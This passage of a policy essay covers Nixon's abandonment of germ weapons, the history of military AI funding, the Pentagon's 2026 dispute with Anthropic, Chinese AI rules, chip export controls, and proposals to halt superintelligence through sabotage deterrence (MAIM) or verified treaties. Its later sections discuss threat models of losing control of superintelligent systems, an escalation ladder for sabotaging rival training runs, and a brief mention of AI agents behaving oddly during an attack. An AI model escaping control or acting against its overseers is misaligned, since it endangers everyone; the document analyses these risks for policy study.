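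### Nixon and germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War. It gave them up during the Cold War, when it faced a foreign threat that Tokugawa Japan did not have.

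Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. A review that year had also led officials to doubt their military value. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they are little help in a battle. Wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, and a disease might spread to allies or to the attacker's own troops. The United States could also already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying in private that he would never use germs, and that if anybody used them on the United States, he would reply with nuclear weapons.

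A second argument was closer to the one attributed to St Vincent. Nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make, which keeps most countries from having them, but germ weapons could be much cheaper. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States had nothing to gain by developing a weapon that would let small countries threaten it with mass death. If the United States continued, it would show those countries that the weapon was worth having and perhaps how to make it.

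The two arguments are in tension, because weaker states would gain nothing by copying a useless weapon. In fact, large American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over enormous areas. Germ weapons were probably of little value to the United States, which had better ways to destroy a city, but of high value to a country without those alternatives.

The Army's biological warfare staff stood to lose most directly if the United States gave up biological weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, wanted to keep the option. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, supported giving it up. Politics helped his case, because the government was already being criticised for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army site in Utah that was testing nerve gas. Nixon could make a popular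 gesture by giving up biological weapons, and the military would lose little.

American restraint has lasted for more than half a century, although not everyone obeyed at once. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite the president's order to destroy it.

### The Soviet programme

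The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It had no inspectors because the signatories had not agreed on how to check one another's laboratories. Any treaty on AI would face the same difficulty.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which made medicines and vaccines in public and developed weapons in secret. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas attribute the expansion partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist who persuaded the leadership that the country was falling behind in genetics. Military money was the surest way to catch up. Ken Alibek, a senior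 Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

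The United States did not resume making germ weapons in the 1980s, even though it publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. If Nixon had given up something the country needed against the Soviet Union, those suspicions should have led to strong pressure to resume. The absence of that pressure is some of the best evidence that American officials really thought the weapons were of little use to them.

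### What the cases say about foreign threats

| Case | Who stood to lose from the weapon | Main reason for restraint | Foreign threat | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton's submarine and mines | Britain, as the leading naval power | Doubt that they would work | High until Trafalgar | Until 1901 for submarines | Better engines and foreign submarines |
| New types of warship | Britain, as owner of the largest fleet | Cost of replacing the fleet | Moderate, mostly from France | Usually a few years | A rival building one |
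| Guns in Japan | The shogun and the samurai | Fear of revolt, and little need for guns | Low until the 1840s | About 250 years, but never complete | Western warships |
| US germ weapons | The United States, if weaker states copied them | Low military value and fear of their spread | High, but nuclear weapons met it | More than 50 years so far | Nothing yet |

Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that foreign threats make blocking rarer fits three of the four cases fairly well. Pitt paid for Fulton's mines while an invasion army was waiting across the Channel, and British interest faded after Trafalgar. The Royal Navy adopted ironclads when France did. The Japanese government relaxed its controls when foreign warships arrived. But if threats made no difference and each case had an even chance of fitting, three or more would still fit about 31 per cent of the time.

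Even that calculation is generous, because only the Japanese case directly tests the prediction, which is about rulers who fear losing power at home. In the British and American cases, the danger was that a weapon would help foreign countries. Britain may also have had other reasons to hold back Fulton's mines, since they had failed at Boulogne and his chief supporter died three months after Trafalgar.

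Nixon's decision looks like the exception, because he gave up a weapon while facing a powerful enemy. It can be reconciled with the model, in which a threat encourages a ruler to adopt only what would help against that threat. But if every weapon that a threatened government gives up counts as having little value, no case could contradict the prediction. A fair test would judge the weapon's value from what officials knew before they decided. In 1969 they knew from trials that germ weapons could work, but they also had a nuclear arsenal that made those weapons unnecessary. The conclusion that germ weapons added little is therefore reasonable, though open to dispute.

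These four cases also share the weakness that Higgs suspected in Ruttan's. They are well known only because somebody held back, or seemed to, so they leave out the many weapons that governments adopted without hesitation and any that a nervous ruler suppressed so early that nobody wrote about them.

Germs were also the only weapon of the four that could spread on their own and kill the people who made them. Nixon cited that danger when he gave them up. The Soviet Union experienced it in the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but went on making anthrax at a new plant in Kazakhstan.

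## How governments and armed forces have funded and restricted AI since the 1960s

The US military was the main source of money for AI for much of the past sixty years, but private donors and companies funded it first. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, describes how the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on thinking machines at Dartmouth College in 1956. The foundation's officers were sceptical but gave $7,500, and companies paid for their own researchers.

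IBM was one of those companies, but it soon became less interested, and around 1960 an internal report argued against broad support for AI. The armed services were more patient. The Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic. A military-funded laboratory at MIT gave McCarthy and Marvin Minsky "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" in return for supervising some graduate students.

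### ARPA's open-ended grants

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He argued that advanced command-and-control systems would depend on AI, but he took a broad view of what counted, so researchers could study theorem proving, language or robot hand-eye coordination. MIT's Project MAC, which worked on letting many people share one computer, spent roughly a third of its budget of about $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

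ARPA also funded large AI centres at Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. Newell later said that nothing like this support "had been in our wildest imaginings". ARPA provided most of the country's AI funding from the 1960s to the 1990s, and the National Research Council finds that federal agencies supplied the vast majority of university research funding for computing as a whole. IBM had lost interest and few universities could afford the computers, so nobody was ready to take ARPA's place. Military money almost certainly sped up AI in these years.

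The military got little it could use at first. The Stanford Research Institute described its Shakey project as a search for machines that could gather information in a hostile environment. The robot it built could plan its own route around a few rooms, but it was no help to soldiers because the rooms had to be carefully prepared. Later researchers used its planning methods for decades.

### The Mansfield Amendment

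In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to funding basic research with "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function or operation. Its supporters acted because they thought the military had too much influence over American science, not because they saw AI as a threat to military leaders. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but ARPA's managers kept asking researchers to justify their work by its military usefulness.

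The amendment changed the kind of AI research ARPA funded more than it changed the amount of funding. The National Research Council finds that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

Speech recognition was one project that lost its funding under this kind of scrutiny. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted it to handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words from a few people in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest and may have exceeded the target, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. Some managers thought the programme had failed, so ARPA ended it and did not fund speech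 research on a large scale again until 1984.

Slow computers probably delayed dictation software more than the gap in grants did. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM in 1975 and built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary. The program took about an hour on a large computer to decode one sentence. More grants could have improved it, but it would have had to run roughly a thousand times faster to keep up with a speaker. The Bakers founded their own company in 1982, won DARPA contracts from 1986, and in 1997 started selling a program that took ordinary dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

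Funding cuts did more damage in Britain. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, who was not an AI specialist, wrote a very sceptical survey of the field for the Science Research Council, a civilian funding body. The council cut its support, AI research shrank to a few universities, and the government did not fund it on a large scale again until 1983. Lighthill thought AI had produced too little, and neither he nor the American managers who ended the speech programme worried that it would become too capable.

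### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA set out to build machine intelligence. It spent an extra $1 billion on the programme over ten years, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, pictured a pyramid with chip-making services at the bottom, then better chips, new kinds of computer and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA planned to develop all the layers together so that each would be ready when the next needed it. The finished machines were meant to run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

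DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked the plan to President Reagan's military build-up and to Congress's worries about Japan, which had started its own programme to build intelligent computers. Japan was an American ally, so its programme threatened US companies more than US territory. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn also conceived the DARPA programme as "a source of patronage for his professional family". Foreign competition helped persuade Congress, and computer scientists could use the money for work they already wanted to do.

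The armed services needed persuading too. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists what DARPA offered them: robotic vehicles for the Army, software to help the Navy manage battles, and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force. The associate would advise pilots without replacing them, so it was easy to offer to an air force run by pilots.

The robotic vehicle was a van with cameras that, in its first public demonstration in 1985, followed about a kilometre of road at less than walking pace. Shadows could confuse it. DARPA also wanted a general-purpose expert system, a program that would apply specialists' rules to whatever subject it was given. It never got one. Companies were selling expert systems for single tasks, but these tended to fail when practice or knowledge changed even slightly. In 1987 a new head of the computing office, Jack Schwartz,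 began cutting AI funding because he didn't think the technology was ready. By the early 1990s the agency had dropped the goal of machine intelligence and was promoting faster computers instead.

The $1 billion did buy some useful things. DARPA expanded MOSIS, which cut the cost of making experimental chips by putting many researchers' designs on one wafer. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* contrasts MOSIS's success with the much more mixed results of DARPA's purchases of expensive computers for AI laboratories. Work on parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, fed into later supercomputers. A DARPA planning tool called DART helped the US military schedule transport around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director, who had an obvious interest in defending the agency's spending, claimed that the savings repaid thirty years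 of AI research.

Carnegie Mellon also kept working on vehicles. In 1995 its DARPA-funded computer steered a van for all but 52 miles of a 2,849-mile journey across the United States. *Artificial Intelligence*, in which researchers argue for federal funding, cites the trip as an achievement.

Critics disagree about the lesson. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, presents the programme's collapse as a warning to the military. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money in the same period, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had backed networking instead. But DARPA had already done so, since the web runs on the internet, which grew out of ARPA's network. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. That seems the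 best explanation, because the programme, like the nuclear aircraft, had money and a rival but faced a central problem that nobody knew how to solve.

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write. Much of their development took place outside military programmes. The US Navy paid for an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but ARPA put most of its AI money into programs built on rules and symbols. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to make neural networks practical, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked American AI's dependence on military money. In 2012 he and two students beat every rival in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, using two graphics chips designed for video games.

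### What the Pentagon buys now

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 was its first with a separate line for autonomy and AI, which came to $13.4 billion. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that the line covered drones, ground vehicles, ships, underwater craft and their supporting software. Only $200 million of it, about 1.5 per cent, was specifically for AI and automation. For 2027 the department requested more than $50 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones, but nearly all of that depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill. These figures are requests and may differ from the funding the department receives.

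Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. That is 54 times the Pentagon's 2026 budget line for autonomy and AI. The comparison is rough, because the companies' total includes data centres that also do non-AI work, such as storing photographs and running payrolls, and the Pentagon's includes airframes and hulls. But even if only a tenth of the companies' spending were for AI, it would be more than five times the Pentagon's budget line.

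The department's contracts with frontier developers are small by these standards. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A year later it gave Accenture an $821 million order to connect its data systems, provide cybersecurity and staff a help desk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. This was slightly more than the four developers could receive combined. The department also runs GenAI.mil, a site where its staff can use commercial models.

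The Pentagon's recent reorganisations also appear to favour commercial technology. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the department's innovation offices under a single chief technology officer. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* describes one of them, the Defense Innovation Unit, as adopting commercial technology "at the pace of industry". Hegseth also planned to turn the post of assistant secretary for critical technologies into one for commercial technologies. The Pentagon's main AI office had already abolished its own technology directorate, to which it had allocated more than $340 million in 2024. In MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*, an official said the office still had strong technical staff in its other directorates.

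On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, promised "decisive military superiority across every domain", but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes and partnerships continued unchanged. The office's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command, which the Pentagon is making a permanent programme.

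Who runs the software matters more than what the office is called. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website listed only two officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was in charge of Maven. The Pentagon may have been between appointments, but anyone worried that a few people could misuse military AI would want to know who those people were.

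Whether the armed forces are customers or sponsors depends on whether developers would do the same work without them. A promise to buy can be sponsorship, as it was when missile designers ordered integrated circuits that few others could afford. Frontier developers have plenty of other buyers, so the Pentagon is mainly a customer for general-purpose models. It is still a sponsor of armed drones, because they have no lawful civilian market.

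### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tried to dictate terms to Anthropic even though it already used the company's models on its classified networks. Anthropic accepted most military work, including intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would remove both exclusions.

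Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon could label it a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The Pentagon could also try to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon would be treating his company as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it.

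Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough. He said he had offered to do joint research with the Pentagon to improve them, and that it had not accepted. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic excluded, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. They had a point, since voters can't remove Amodei. But the government also influences what is lawful, and in June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

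On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. OpenAI accepted the wording on lawful use but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons.

Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. The cases concerned how the government could treat a supplier, so the judges were not ruling on whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

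The dispute is evidence against the idea that the Pentagon wants to suppress advanced AI, because Hegseth was demanding fewer limits on its use. It fits better with the view that people in power want machines that obey them and see a supplier's right to refuse as a threat. The support is weak, though, because any large buyer dislikes restrictions on what it has paid for. The dispute also shows how little a frontier developer depends on the Pentagon. After losing the work, Anthropic kept releasing more capable models to its other customers.

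### Calls for a national project

Some people wanted the government to do much more than buy AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The commission defined this as AI that equals or exceeds people in every kind of mental work and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition is closer to superintelligence than to a human-level agent.

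Despite the comparison, the commission wanted Congress to fund and authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies rather than gather the scientists in a government laboratory. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry top priority for scarce supplies. Aschenbrenner had predicted earlier that year that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

The Genesis Mission is the US government's nearest equivalent so far to a Manhattan Project for AI. Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, November 2025), compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the programme aims to speed up science with AI, not to build a human-level agent. The order requires the energy secretary to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and to try to demonstrate an AI platform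 on at least one of them within 270 days. The deadline applies only if money is available.

Other measures have mostly let the government watch what companies build. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" but says that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, until 1 August to devise a voluntary system for companies to show them their models. Also in June, a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have had Pentagon analysts track China's progress towards artificial general intelligence, without asking them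 to build it.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Seven months earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories. Under the accord, each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks both. A board committee receives the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

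On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, and it will not be a research laboratory. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

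The force could still lead to regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that the force's reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Critics in Congress doubt that a task force can replace enforceable rules. Clayton has made the same argument as West Point, saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

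By late 2026, the US government had neither started a national project to build human-level agents nor tried to block them. The lack of a project does not necessarily show reluctance, because companies were already spending far more on AI than Congress was likely to approve. A president who wants the technology can save public money by leaving its development to companies, but gives up some control over who gets it.

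### Chinese money and Chinese aims

Chinese armed forces also buy AI. China's 2019 defence white paper says intelligent warfare is on the horizon. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of this was for analysing intelligence, predicting equipment failures and operating uncrewed vehicles. The estimate is old and excludes secret contracts, so the true figure could be much higher. It is also weak evidence about human-level agents, because most of the purchases were narrow tools.

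The Chinese state spends more on its civilian AI industry than the US government does. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, and the state-owned Bank of China promised the industry 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years. A month later the technology company Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years. The state's share of the funding is hard to calculate because bank loans have to be repaid and local governments add their own subsidies, but it is probably larger than in the United States.

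It is harder to tell whether Chinese leaders want human-level agents. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong* AI. The word can mean "general", as in artificial general intelligence, or "general-purpose", which would describe an ordinary chatbot. Two years later, Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo about AI and emphasised applications, self-reliance and keeping the technology safe and controllable. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027. Ding's argument about spreading technology through an economy would support this sort of policy.

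Chinese businessmen are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has said its goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described superintelligence as his company's eventual aim. The government has let them pursue these goals and has helped to finance the industry, but it could be subsidising AI companies for the sake of factories and exports without sharing their founders' hopes. A secret military project is also possible, though it would need large numbers of scarce chips, some of which China can't lawfully buy because of American export controls.

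### What Chinese rules restrict

China's domestic rules are one place to look for signs that its leaders fear AI could replace them. The main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. To keep chatbots useful, the standard also says a model should refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it is supposed to answer.

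The 2023 rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A laboratory, a company developing software for its own use, or the army can build a far more capable system without passing the tests. None of these Chinese rules limits the amount of computing used in training, whereas the Sanders bill in the United States would restrict training above a certain amount, regardless of the system's output.

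China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, mainly regulate conduct. They cover systems that imitate a person's character and form emotional relationships with users. Regulators' December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. It also repeated the usual bans on content that endangers national security. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the rules approached. This removed a product but did not stop either company from training better models.

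These rules could still slow capability a little. Engineers who spend months teaching a model to avoid forbidden subjects have less time to improve its reasoning, and a company that loses a popular product has less money for research. But a government trying to prevent human-level agents would be unlikely to start by restricting virtual girlfriends. The rules are consistent with a party that worries about what citizens read and how they behave, and that expects to control AI companies.

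Chinese officials have also put some limits on autonomous AI. In March 2026 they warned government agencies and state-owned banks against installing OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a person's computer, because of the risk of data leaks and other security problems on office computers. Private companies remained free to develop such agents, and a district of Shenzhen was then drafting subsidies for companies that built products with OpenClaw.

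## Whether states would block a rival's AI or agree to stop

A government can fund AI at home while suppressing it abroad. The Trump administration has left American companies largely free to build what they like, but it restricts the chips their Chinese competitors can buy. These policies are consistent, because a government that adopts both wants the technology for itself but not for its rival.

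If a ruler fears AI itself, banning it at home would not protect him from a foreign system. To stop that system, he could sabotage the project, cut off its supplies or reach an agreement with the government behind it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to choose sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They imagine a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. The first state loses either way, so it has reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the rival holds back because it knows this.

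They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, followed by covert attacks that spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. It then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles, and finally a wider conflict. They doubt missiles would be necessary. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers realise it.

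The strategy also advises governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make advanced chips at home, so it doesn't assume that states will give up AI. The threat of sabotage is meant to stop only a bid for dominance, and it works only if several conditions are met.

The threatened state must first be able to find the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, because a huge data centre is visible to satellites and one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let spies into most AI companies. Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress if a better algorithm can achieve the same result with fewer of them. In 2026, OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect its own agents' odd behaviour with the attack on Hugging Face, which supports Arnold's view.

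Hendrycks and colleagues would supplement spying with inspections. A state that could sabotage a data centre has leverage to demand access to it. They suggest that an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was creating a dangerous model, which would keep other secrets from foreign inspectors. They admit that this is speculative, and both governments would also have to trust the AI.

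The state must also know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the point at which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. Even if that made progress only ten times faster, a spy agency that was a month late would have missed ten months' worth of development at today's pace. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) for earlier and clearer red lines. But an earlier line would also catch more harmless projects. If AI did 20 per cent of a company's research one year and 40 per cent the next, neither figure would be an obvious reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining the thresholds is an open-ended problem with no purely technical solution.

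The sabotage would also have to do lasting damage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy but finds it implausible that sabotage would stop AI for good, though it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. If each attack had an 80 per cent chance of success and delayed a project by a year, the chance of five attacks in a row succeeding would be only about one in three. Hendrycks and colleagues want only a postponement, during which states would agree on ways to check one another.

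The builder might also protect its data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building it underground would take three to five times as long, bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in a 1972 treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

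Finally, the victim must not respond by starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this risk by making the escalation ladder clear in advance, improving cyberweapons so that nobody needs missiles, and building data centres far from cities. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The comparison seems weakest on the risk of war, because a government whose threat fails under MAIM has to attack a country that has not attacked it and hope for a mild reply, whereas under mutual assured destruction it keeps the peace by doing nothing.

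Earlier cases suggest that governments hesitate to attack the weapons programmes of strong countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could do little in return. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons at the time. China tested a bomb in 1964 and now has hundreds.

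*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to their critics, compares deterrence with the alternatives. An unreliable threat may be better than none. A government that sees a 50 per cent chance of losing a $100 billion project might build more slowly or let inspectors in. It would be much less likely to stop funding AI altogether, since the threat under MAIM applies only to the last stage of the race.

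### Chip controls

The United States has so far relied on a less violent form of suppression, restricting exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and use frontier models for military and civilian purposes. That aim goes further than the controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which are mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

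The controls have been loosened as well as tightened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. By late 2026 the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

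Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, issued a rule to prevent this (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other listed countries. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips will be diverted.

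The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would take about 39 days to do 10^24 operations, and more than a year to reach the 10^25 at which the Sanders bill would restrict training. That is enough for ordinary business, but hardly enough for a leading model. Because a Chinese company could rent 750 chips in each of several places, the rule adds together data centres that are linked and share work. Enforcement will depend on exporters and data-centre operators finding out who owns their customers.

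It is much harder to tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His complaint is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, though he had a reason to want the ban lifted. A few months later DeepSeek released a strong model trained on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first rules. The controls did not stop DeepSeek, but its engineers had to put effort into working around the H800's slower connections between chips.

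In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Some of that gap would probably exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more. Nobody can observe how the Chinese industry would have developed with unlimited chips, so seven months is at best a rough upper limit on how much the controls had widened the gap by then.

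Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, and low orders could mean either that Chinese companies have found other supplies or that their government would rather they used Chinese chips. In the second case, the controls may be helping China build an independent chip industry that would eventually make the controls useless.

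A delay of a few months matters if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive. It matters less if Ding is right that countries gain most from using AI widely, although a shortage of chips would also make widespread use harder. Either way, the controls don't stop China from trying, and they give its government another reason to pay for AI research and chip factories.

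### What an agreement would have to count

If sabotage is dangerous and chip controls only cause delay, rivals might do better to stop together. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt they would. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. Because the two governments don't trust each other, most of the proposal is about how each could check that the other was complying.

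Inspectors would mainly count chips, which are easier to track than ideas because few companies can make the best ones. Under the proposal, governments would have to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level in the Sanders bill. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that limit, so a few enthusiasts with that many chips would not be an urgent problem.

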